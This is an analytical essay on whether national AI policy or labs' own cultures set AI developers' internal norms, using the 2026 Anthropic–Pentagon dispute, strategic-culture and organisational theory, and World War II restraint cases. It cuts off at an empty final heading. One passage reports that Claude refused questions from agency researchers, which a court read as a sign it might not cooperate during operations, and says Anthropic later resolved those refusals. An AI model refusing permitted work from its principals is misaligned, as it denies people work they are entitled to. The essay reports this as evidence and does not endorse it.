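# How far national AI policy governs the internal norms of AI developers

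## National posture, lab norms and the choices they affect

A small number of companies and institutes train the general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Most are private firms, but armed forces, intelligence services and civilian ministries use their models. Each lab has its own views on what customers may do with a model, when it is ready for release and when work on it should stop, and governments have views on these questions too.

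In early 2026, US government policy conflicted with a lab's norms when Anthropic held to two limits on the use of its Claude models and the government moved to shut the company out of defence work. The dispute raises the general question of how far a government's policy, and the national history behind it, determine what the labs on its territory regard as acceptable. Answering it requires distinguishing a country's inherited habits from its current policy, and a lab's published rules from its conduct.

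### Strategic culture and policy posture

The political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term "strategic culture" in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a report for the American research institute RAND, to address a specific problem in nuclear planning. American planners of the 1970s had developed "limited nuclear options" on the assumption that if deterrence failed, both sides would still show restraint by choosing targets and weapons that limited the damage. This would work only if both sides understood restraint in the same way, and Snyder argued that Soviet decision-makers might not. Their thinking had developed in different organisations and under different political and technical constraints, which may have inclined them to limit damage by their own efforts rather than through tacit cooperation with the enemy. They might therefore respond to American restraint in ways that American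 planners had not expected.

The planners' assumption rested on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, which analysts of the time often applied to players with no nationality. Echevarria (2013) recounts in *Strategic Culture* that Snyder objected to these "generic strategists" and thought the differences between the two countries were durable enough to count as culture rather than "mere policy". Snyder's definition of strategic culture included the ideas, emotional responses and habits of behaviour that members of a national community learn by instruction or imitation and share. Later writers applied the term beyond nuclear doctrine, and in its general sense it means the beliefs and habits about force and security that a state's decision-makers inherit from its history.

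Snyder attached three cautions to the idea. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Deep-rooted beliefs can change, though slowly, as technology and other conditions change. In a crisis, immediate temptations and constraints may also influence what a country does, so even a correct account of its culture describes only a tendency, not what it will decide. Scholars still dispute whether culture in this sense causes anything, and Echevarria advises policymakers to avoid the concept.

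A national AI policy posture is what a government currently wants from AI and its developers, as shown by its strategies, orders, laws, contracts and sanctions. It can change between administrations or within one. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing on questions for the US Congress, describe how quickly this happened in Washington. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 12 June the Department of Commerce reportedly placed export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls were lifted on 30 June. Also in June, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models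 before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this request as a sharp turn in policy.

American strategic culture did not change and then revert within eighteen days. If a lab rewrites a rule within weeks of a new order, national posture is the more likely influence, though the lab may have had its own reasons. Culture is a possible explanation only for patterns that outlast several governments.

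A government's posture can also be inconsistent. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials pointed out in an October 2026 court filing that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for its cybersecurity capabilities while excluding the company as a supplier.

### Lab norms, stated and practised

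Lab norms are the shared expectations inside a lab about what it should and should not build, permit, release or disclose. This adapts, with little change, a definition from the study of international politics, which the Carnegie Endowment (2017) gives as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". The expectation has to be collective, so one engineer's private scruple is not a norm. It concerns what is proper, which separates a norm from a routine such as launching products on Tuesdays. It also applies to people in a particular role, so a researcher may think weapons work acceptable at a defence contractor but wrong at her own lab.

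The Carnegie Endowment also warns that people in policy debates often use the word "norm" for instruments that are not norms. A lab's usage policy is one such instrument. It may record an expectation that staff already hold, or it may be an attempt to create one. It may also be published without anyone at the lab acting on it. Stated norms, meaning what a lab's published policies contain, can therefore differ from practised norms, meaning what the lab does when following the policy puts it at a disadvantage. Staff can also share a firm but unwritten expectation, which outsiders will tend to miss.

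*Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 sociology paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation for the gap. It proposes that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources and improves the odds of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. To keep these benefits without disrupting the work, organisations loosen the tie between structure and daily activity, which is called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying. A lab might, for example, publish a safety framework with testing thresholds and staff an office to maintain it, but let a product team set release dates without consulting that office.

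An observer cannot tell the two sorts of norm apart when a lab loses nothing by following its policy, because the lab acts the same whether or not it believes in the policy. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its two limits with a contract of up to $200 million at stake, which is fairly good evidence that it practised those particular norms. The dispute provides little evidence about the company's other policies, and none about labs that never faced the same demand.

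### Why states depend on labs they do not own

The American government paid for the first atomic bombs and controlled the laboratories that designed them. With frontier AI, companies raised the money for computing and hired the researchers, and governments became involved largely as customers. Harris and Cho describe reported uses of Claude across the Department of Defense and the national security agencies in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic has said that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks.

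It is harder to tell how deeply the government depends on the labs. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. A large state with several suppliers can apparently replace one of them, at least for many tasks, so it depends more on the labs as a group than on any single firm. Its dependence on one firm grows when that firm's model can do something other models cannot, which is why the former officials brought up Mythos.

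A government that buys a model also depends on the developer that trained its behaviour, and adding suppliers does not remove that dependence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government use, after deployment. The judges still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. That reasoning seems to apply to almost any outside developer.

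### How states act on labs, and labs on states

A government has several means of moving a lab, and they differ a good deal in how directly they touch its norms.

- Contracts offer money and access in exchange for terms, as with the four Pentagon agreements of July 2025.
- Exclusion from procurement takes public business away. In March 2026 the Secretary of War made a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic, a finding that keeps a supplier's product out of defence systems and out of contractors' defence work.
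- Regulation creates legal duties: the European Union's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them.
- Export controls restrict who abroad may obtain a model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed for eighteen days in June 2026.
- Travel controls keep people and their knowledge at home. Press reports in 2025 described limits on foreign travel by staff of the Chinese lab DeepSeek.
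- Subsidy lowers the cost of work that a government favours; India's government, for instance, helps selected domestic developers with computing.
- Ownership puts the lab inside the state. Abu Dhabi's government runs the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models.
- Informal pressure works without legal force. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits.

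The designation can affect more than Anthropic's sales to the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that under it the government could forbid contractors, subcontractors and other vendors to use Anthropic's products, so even firms with no objection to the lab have a reason to drop it. Harris and Cho report such caution among contractors, but also a surge in public adoption of Claude, which suggests that a state's punishment can attract customers to a lab as well as drive them away. The former officials argued that if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation, no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely. That is a prediction in an advocate's brief, and confirming it would require evidence from other labs' later conduct.

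Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The companies soon attached dates to the accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they undertook to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House announced that the companies wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

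The simplest way for a lab to resist a state is to refuse a request, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. A lab can also withdraw from work it has already begun. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Labs have less visible influence through their expertise, because officials who want to regulate or audit a model need help from the people who built it. The government and the companies covered by the White House accord held talks on how to carry it out. Labs also lobby to change the rules. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to override state AI laws.

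Litigation lets a lab contest a state's decision before a third party. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, a judge found unlawful retaliation and ruled for the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged that ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government had to win only one of the cases to put contractors that rely on Claude at legal risk.

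### Four kinds of safety-relevant choice

Pressure in either direction matters for safety when it changes something a lab decides. Safety-relevant choices fall into four kinds.

One of these choices is which uses of a model to permit. A lab makes it through usage restrictions, terms in a policy or contract that forbid a customer certain uses. Anthropic's two exceptions were usage restrictions. The company held that current frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Better models could overturn the engineering claim about reliability, but not the claim about rights.

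A release-or-pause decision is a choice to release a model, withhold it or stop work on it. OpenAI made an early one in 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse.

Testing and disclosure covers what a lab checks before release, which outsiders it lets check, and what it tells them. The 30-day assessment that Trump asked for in June 2026 belongs in this category, although a government that finds something alarming during the assessment will presumably also want a say over release.

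The last kind is the behaviour trained into the model, including which requests it refuses. Unlike a usage restriction, which binds the customer by contract, trained behaviour stays with the model whatever the contract says. The Washington case involved both. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the government's evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a breach of its terms of use. The court took both as support for a reasonable fear that the model might fail to cooperate during active operations. Lawyers can renegotiate a term of use, but fixing a refusal usually takes technical work by the developer. Anthropic later resolved the refusals at issue.

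### The main labs and their governments

The only broad comparison of government intentions available here is a few years old. In *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) compared the national AI plans of 54 countries by running a statistical topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, over 213 policy documents. American and Chinese policies had the most depth in basic research, and European Union policies in data governance and ethics. The comparison covers what governments had written by 2023, but not what they have since done to labs.

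The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its government wants to lead the world in AI and resists slowing development, but in 2026 it began asking labs for assessments and audits.

China's leading labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The state treats AI as a main driver of industrial upgrading, sets targets for it in national plans and regulates what public-facing models may produce.

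The European Union's best-known lab is Mistral AI, in Paris. The EU prioritizes binding rules on general-purpose models, while the French government also promotes Mistral as a way to depend less on American suppliers.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators and on its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The country's most prominent lab, Google DeepMind, is based in London and has an American owner, so the British and American governments both have some power over it.

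## What theories of culture predict

Scholars of strategic culture have written mostly about armies and governments, and few have applied the idea to AI. Farrell and Payne do so in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, a chapter of Kartchner, Bowen and Johnson's *Routledge handbook of strategic culture* (2024). They hold that culture operates in organisations, in nations and internationally, and expect it to shape the development and use of military AI at each level. They see early signs of difference between the United States, Russia and China. They also consider how AI may change strategic cultures.

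Payne (2021) argued that British norms would make British military AI very different from Chinese military AI. He distinguished the wider culture of a society, including its ethics, from the narrower culture of an organisation, such as an army's habit of telling junior officers what to achieve and letting them decide how. As a precedent, he cited the tank, which rival armies used in very different ways in the 1930s. They all had tanks, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference, although geography, money and the expected enemy might explain some of it.

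Applying this theory to labs takes an extra step, because a lab is usually a private company with mostly civilian customers. The three levels of culture would also have different effects. National culture should make labs in one country resemble each other, while organisational culture should make them differ. Farrell and Payne add that scientific communities may develop shared views of what is appropriate and effective, which would make labs in different countries alike. A theory that allows all three effects fits almost any pattern unless it specifies how much each level matters.

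### Whether culture can explain behaviour

The main dispute in the field is whether culture includes what people do. Colin Gray, one of the first generation of writers on strategic culture, argues in *Strategic culture as context* (1999) that it does. He counts "preferred methods of operation" as part of culture, along with ideas, attitudes, traditions and habits of mind. He argues that people cannot step outside their culture to act, so Germans "cannot help but be Germans" even when they have to fight a war they would not have chosen. Gray treats culture as the context that gives an action its meaning, and does not claim that it reliably causes the action. Britain, for example, had a strongly maritime tradition when it sent a mass army to the Continent in the First World War. On Gray's reading, culture explains why that role felt so alien to the British, but not why they took it on.

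Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies Chinese strategy, argues that culture cannot explain behaviour if it is defined to include behaviour. Anything a state did would then be evidence of its culture, and no observation could count against the theory. He defines culture as only the taken-for-granted ideas about military force that lead decision-makers to rank some options above others. Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, reduces these ideas to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. In a hyper-militarist culture, the prevailing view is that conflict is very common, that one side's gain is largely the other's loss, and that violence works very well. An analyst can look for these ideas in metaphors, historical analogies and statements about cause and effect, note which statements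 are consistently missing, and then test whether culture explains the state's behaviour better than other factors do.

Johnston argues that a culture might exist and still fail to explain behaviour, because standard procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's moves may prevent it from influencing decisions. One country may also contain competing cultures. In China he finds a hyper-militarist one, a more conventional one focused on national interest and sovereignty, and a liberal one based on trust in trade and international institutions. He therefore advises against naming strategic cultures after countries.

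Johnston and Gray disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In his reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston wrote that both of them regarded strategic cultures as critical to explaining how groups think and act regarding force. Gray conceded that early work, including his own, had sometimes been "perilously tautological". *What is the context?* (Poore 2003) finds an inconsistency in Gray's position. Gray accepts that geography and other material conditions can push states into acting against their cultural preferences, which makes culture one influence among several, a view he had rejected. Poore would remove the inconsistency by treating culture as the context for everything, so that material facts matter only as people interpret them. He also asks how Johnston could measure a culture or tell when a new one had become dominant.

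The dispute matters for labs because the two definitions lead to different readings of the same evidence. If the Pentagon makes the same demand of two American labs, and one accepts while the other refuses, both responses are American under Gray's definition, since acceptance fits a tradition of patriotic service and refusal fits one of private conscience and lawsuits. This may help an official understand what a refusal means, as Gray intended, but it cannot establish whether national culture determined either response. An analyst trying to establish that needs evidence of the culture or posture that is separate from the labs' conduct, as Johnston requires. Jeffrey Legro's study of armed forces in the Second World War is a historical test of this kind.

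Johnston's method also has a drawback. Beliefs found in speeches and documents may be ideals that nobody acts on, a possibility Gray credits Johnston with pointing out. The same problem arises with a lab's stated norms.

Like Snyder, Gray expects culture to change slowly, and he doubts that anything that shifts noticeably from one decade to the next should be called culture. He also accepts that a country can contain smaller cultures, such as those of submariners, naval aviators or a generation that lived through the same war. By that reasoning, a lab could have its own culture, formed by the experience of its founders and staff.

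A sceptic may doubt that culture is needed to explain national patterns among AI labs. In *Culture Clash*, Desch (1998) concluded that cultural theories can usefully supplement, but are unlikely to replace, realist theories, which explain what states do by power and threat. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, attributes differences in how countries adopt military AI partly to their "innovation ecosystems". A country's mix of firms, funders and universities could therefore produce a national pattern among its labs without any inherited belief about force.

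### How pressure reaches a lab

Organisational sociology offers more specific mechanisms. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Powell noticed that colourfully dressed students would dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

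DiMaggio and Powell identified three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, above all the state. Imitative ("mimetic") pressure arises when people are unsure what to do and copy someone who seems to know. Professional ("normative") pressure comes from shared training and from the standards that members of an occupation set for one another.

All three pressures could act on a lab. A government can threaten to cancel its contracts. If the lab's managers are unsure how dangerous a model must be before they withhold it, they can copy another lab's threshold. The lab's researchers may have trained with people at rival labs and brought the same expectations to work.

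The pressures differ in geographic reach. A government's coercion is strongest at home, although export controls and conditions on market access extend it abroad. Labs in other countries can imitate a policy as soon as it is published, and professional expectations spread as people move and papers circulate. If American labs change a rule after an American order and Chinese and European labs do not, coercion is a plausible explanation. If labs in all three places adopt the same rule within a few months, imitation or shared professional standards become more likely.

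Similarity between organisations does not alone show which pressure caused it. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers came to treat this similarity as the cause of an idea's spread, although the original theory treated it as a possible result.

Coercion may also change only a lab's written policies. *Institutionalized Organizations*, which supplied the idea of decoupling, adds that formal structures can be disconnected from each other as well as from daily work. A lab might write a safety framework with regulators in mind and a usage policy with military customers in mind, and never reconcile the two. When national posture changes, decoupling should mean that policy texts change quickly and practice changes later or not at all. A study that relies on published policies will then overstate the state's influence.

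The political scientist Peter Feaver studied a similar problem between governments and their armed forces. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treats civilian leaders as a principal and the military as their agent. The military knows more about the work than civilian leaders do and may want something different. It can do what they want or "shirk", which for Feaver includes energetically pursuing its own preferences. Civilian leaders decide how closely to monitor the military and whether to punish it.

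A simplified version of the agent's choice is that it complies when

p × q × C > G

where p is the chance that the principal notices disobedience, q the chance that it then punishes, C the cost of the punishment and G the agent's gain from having its own way. Suppose G is 10, C is 100 and the chance of being noticed is one half. If the principal punishes one case in ten, the expected cost is 5 and the agent disobeys. If it punishes four in ten, the expected cost is 20 and the agent complies. Its beliefs have not changed, so it may go back to its old conduct once the monitoring stops.

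A government has less control over a lab than over an army, because a lab can decline a contract and also answers to investors and other customers. Punishment may even bring the lab new customers, which makes it a weaker deterrent. Officials can read a contract and will notice when a model refuses their requests, but they may never learn which tests a lab skipped. Because permitted uses are easier to monitor, agency theory suggests that governments will change them more easily than internal testing.

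### Drift without a decision

A lab's norms can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. In the years before, engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove it was safe.

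Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier labs face the same conditions. They describe four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, as commercial and national rivals race to be first.
- Earlier success gives false assurance when staff take one uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe.
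- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people with the authority to act, simply because work and reporting lines are divided.
- Oversight loses its independence, as it did when Boeing employees carried out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models builds up inside the companies that develop them, so outside bodies fall further behind each year. This affects Feaver's calculation, because a government that has fallen behind is unlikely to notice a lapse, however severe its penalties.

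Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical". Their three historical cases (the third is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident) all ended in disaster, so the cases illustrate how drift happens but cannot show how often it leads to failure. Barkett and colleagues also concede that safety researchers' resignations and revised lab policies are as consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions as they are with drift.

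A proposed test would distinguish learning from drift in AI labs' safety norms. Researchers would collect successive versions of labs' safety policies, code whether each became stricter or more permissive, and compare the dates with outside events. Revisions should follow new safety information if labs are learning, and competitors' moves if norms are drifting. Drift should also make the language more permissive over time.

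Barkett and colleagues would extend the analysis to states, which also compete over AI and revise their strategies, export rules, and procurement and testing standards. The comparison could show whether safety commitments erode differently under governments than under market pressure. They admit that their paper partly blends the two levels, although a company and a state programme have quite different incentives. Their dating test would also need to include changes in national posture as a third set of events. For example, a lab might loosen a policy a week after a rival's release and two days after a government order. A researcher who didn't have the date of the order would attribute the change to the rival's release.

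### Four accounts of who leads

These mechanisms support four competing accounts of the relation between national posture and lab norms.

The state-led account holds that national posture determines AI developers' internal norms. Its strongest argument is that a state can make laws, award contracts and exclude suppliers, so no lab can keep a norm for long if its government is determined to break it. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska give a moral version in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley grew up with the American state's support and that its engineers have a duty to help defend the country. But this is a claim about what companies owe, and they would hardly need to make it if companies already followed the state's wishes.

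On the lab-led account, founders, staff and professional communities decide a lab's internal norms. Its boldest premise comes from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies are geopolitical powers in their own right and exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space. If he is right, a lab can negotiate with a government and sometimes refuse its demands. But a lab with that power may still choose to share its government's aims, so the power alone doesn't show where the lab's norms come from.

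Supporters of the lobbying account think influence runs mainly from companies to governments. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, warns that government support for AI, as currently structured, expands and concentrates private power. Companies hold so much of the computing power and expertise that even public AI projects tend to send money back to them. One contributor, Max von Thun, argues that some policymakers undermined safeguards in the EU's AI Act because they wanted to promote European champions. Another, Matt Davies, fears that Britain's AI Safety Institute could end up providing voluntary services to large companies. These are critics' arguments, and companies can benefit from a policy they did not bring about. The collection itself says that governments use industrial policy to gain geopolitical and economic advantage.

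In the market account, commercial competition shapes both national policy and developers' internal norms. No lab can keep a restriction that puts it at a disadvantage once its rivals have dropped it, and no government wants to burden its companies more than a rival government does. Boeing's history gives the account some support. When Airbus announced a new aircraft, Boeing modified the old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a replacement, and the regulator let the company do much of its own certification. But DiMaggio and Powell argued in 1983 that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organisations alike, which is a difficulty for this account. Frontier AI may be an exception because it has a few companies in intense competition.

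The accounts lead to different expectations when a government changes its posture.

| Account | Labs at home | Labs abroad | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-led | Most move in the direction of the new posture soon afterwards, and move back if it is reversed | Little change | Labs keep their norms at high cost |
| Lab-led | Each responds according to its earlier commitments, so responses differ | Change only if their own staff or leaders change | Labs with very different founders all give way |
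| Lobbying | They already held or sought the new position before the government adopted it | Change only if they lobbied for the same thing | The new posture is one the labs opposed |
| Market | They move with competitors' releases and prices, whatever the date of the new posture | Those facing the same competition move too | Norms change with no competitive event nearby |

It also matters whether the new policy permits labs to change their rules or compels them to. Labs may loosen their rules when a government withdraws a safety requirement, but they do not have to, so a lab that keeps a burdensome rule probably has reasons of its own. If a government instead demands "all lawful uses" and threatens to exclude labs that refuse, a lab that gives way may only be avoiding the penalty.

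### An invented example with six labs

Numbers can help distinguish between these accounts, but they are easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, two states have three labs each, and every lab gets a score from 0 to 10 for how restrictive it is in practice. The labs in State A score 2, 3 and 4, and those in State B score 7, 8 and 9.

The average score for all six labs is 5.5. The squared differences between each score and 5.5 add up to 41.5, which is the total variation. The two states' averages, 3 and 8, are each 2.5 away from 5.5. Squaring 2.5 gives 6.25, and counting that once for each of the six labs gives 37.5, which is the variation between the states. About 90% of the variance therefore lies between the states.

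Now suppose the labs score 2, 5 and 8 in State A and 4, 5 and 6 in State B. Both states average 5, so all of the variance is among labs in the same state.

A figure of 90% does not show that the state decides, nor does 0% show that it has no influence. In the 90% case, State B's labs might be strict because their government requires it, because they copied one another, because their customers prefer it, or because they lobbied for strict rules that their rivals could not meet. The sample is also so small that chance could explain the pattern. If the scores 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 were assigned to the two states at random, three to each, the low and high scores would separate perfectly one time in ten. In the 0% case, State B's government could have forced its labs towards the middle by setting a minimum standard and pressing them not to go much beyond it. This would narrow the spread of their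 scores without changing the average.

Comparing scores before and after a government changes its stance gives more information. Suppose State B's labs start at 7, 8 and 9 and its government then calls for looser rules, while State A's government does nothing.

| What happens | State A | State B | Share of variance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 90% |
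| Only State B's labs loosen, by 3 points each | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| All six labs loosen, by 2 points each | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 90% |
| One lab in State B loosens, by 6 points | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 2, 9 | 33% |

If only State B's labs loosen their norms, the result best fits the state-led account, yet the share of variation between states falls from 90% to 60%. If all six labs loosen by the same amount, the share stays at 90%, but the result better fits the market account because State A's labs loosened without any change in its government's posture. If one lab makes the whole change, State B's average falls by 2 points even though two of its three labs ignored the government.

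The analysis needs more precise dates than "before the order" and "after the order". If State B's labs had already loosened their rules and asked the government to follow, the lobbying account would explain the sequence better. Labs may also act early because they expect an order, so a state's influence can look like the labs' own initiative. Records of what a lab's leaders knew and said before the order would help tell these cases apart.

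## Historical tests: armed forces and weapons laboratories

Between the world wars, the major powers singled out three methods of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany both wanted to keep the limits on all three. The limit on submarine attacks failed within weeks and the one on bombing failed the following year, but the one on gas held throughout the war. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) used these outcomes to test whether an armed service's culture can influence what a state does. He argues that differences in what was at stake cannot explain the pattern, because all three limits applied to the same two states in the same war.

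The strength of the written rules doesn't explain which restraints lasted, either. A treaty forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people on board, and the major powers reaffirmed it in 1936. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas. No treaty covered bombing. Britain and Germany had only an understanding reached at the start of the war, yet it lasted longer than the submarine treaty. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Legro rated each norm by how specific, durable and widely accepted it was, and concluded that the culture of the armed services predicted restraint better than these ratings did.

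### Four explanations of escalation

Accidents tested all three limits, and Legro compares four explanations of why some accidents led to escalation and others did not.

- Friction, an idea from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, treats accidents as largely random. They are likeliest when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- The security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe. Escalation is likely when striking first brings an advantage or waiting could be disastrous.
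- Traditional organisation theory expects similar organisations to behave alike. Armed services want autonomy and prefer to attack, so they should escalate with any weapon they have routines for using.
- Organisational culture, in Legro's version, consists of a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service gives money and talent to the methods it favours, which then look more practical than the ones it neglected.

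If the cultural explanation is right, a service that favours a method of warfare will treat an enemy's accidental use of it as deliberate and stress the advantages of replying in kind. A service that dislikes the method will accept that the use was accidental, keep it quiet and discourage anyone who wants to exploit it.

The table gives Legro's coding of seven cases. "Yes" means that an explanation predicted an accident or escalation, or that one occurred.

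| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional theory | Culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarine sinks the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing, Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing, Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
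| Gas, Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gas, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture matches all seven outcomes, traditional theory matches three, and friction and the security dilemma match two each. These totals probably overstate how well culture explains the outcomes. Traditional theory predicted escalation every time, so it could be right only when escalation occurred. The *Oxley* was a British submarine sunk by mistake, so no limit was at stake. Legro also writes that friction makes escalation equally likely in the three submarine cases, but his table has "no" for two of them and a question mark for the third.

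Legro also judged both the cultures and the outcomes himself, knowing how the war had gone. But much of his evidence about culture comes from doctrine, plans and training that predate the incidents. This partly meets Johnston's demand that evidence of culture be separate from the behaviour the culture is meant to explain.

### The air war of 1940

The German air force, the Luftwaffe, was formally independent of the army but shared the army's view that Germany would win its wars on land. Its planners consistently ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and strategic bombing last. Even the heavy bombers best suited to distant targets had to be able to dive, which made them worse at strategic bombing.

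On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. They returned to the area three nights later, and on 15 May the British government approved a bombing offensive. Germany had made its restraint conditional on Britain's, but it did not retaliate, even though its security service reported the raids. According to one general, Hitler thought that somebody had lost his head or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own. The Luftwaffe was busy supporting the advance through France, but its restraint continued after France fell.

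On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and hit the city instead. They did little damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious and had the crews sent to the infantry. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended restraint in the air war.

Legro attributes the difference to what each air force had prepared for. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF after the First World War, thought the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1, and he was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. Churchill had long doubted that bombing civilians could win a war, and he opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940. He then became prime minister and heard the RAF's case for attacking Germany when Britain had few other plans ready.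 By July he saw unrestricted bombing as the only way to defeat Hitler.

The evidence on Churchill is weaker than the evidence on the Luftwaffe. Legro suspects that Churchill knew the London raid was a mistake and wanted a pretext to bomb Berlin, since in July he had already asked for a plan to do so, to be ready by 1 September. But the claim that Britain had intercepted Hitler's order not to bomb London rests on one uncorroborated interview, and Legro accepts that historians still dispute Churchill's motives.

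### Submarine captains under similar orders

The submarine cases bear more directly on whether a government can dictate an organisation's norms, because both navies had told their captains to obey the treaty. Hitler wanted to avoid a wider war with Britain and America, and the German submarine command repeated the order on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening Joseph Lemp, commanding U-30, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died.

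Lemp said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Neither was true. The evening was clear, and he had come close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Legro attributes the mistake to Lemp's training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade and taught his captains never to miss an opportunity. The captains had so little practice in telling permitted targets from forbidden ones that they needed written instructions just before the war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure no German submarine was responsible, and only Dönitz thought one might be.

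The Royal Navy considered the battleship the decisive weapon and the submarine a tool of weaker powers, and it did not train submariners to attack merchant shipping. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the treaty required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it without warning. He later wrote that he had felt bound by international law, which his superiors had specifically stressed.

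Two captains are too few to rule out differences of temperament. Enforcement also differed. Lemp received only a minimal rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*, while the airmen who bombed London lost their posts. In Feaver's terms, a captain who expected such mild punishment had little reason to hold back. His superiors' leniency may itself reflect the navy's culture, but an outsider would find it hard to separate the effect of culture from that of enforcement.

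### The objection from power and interest

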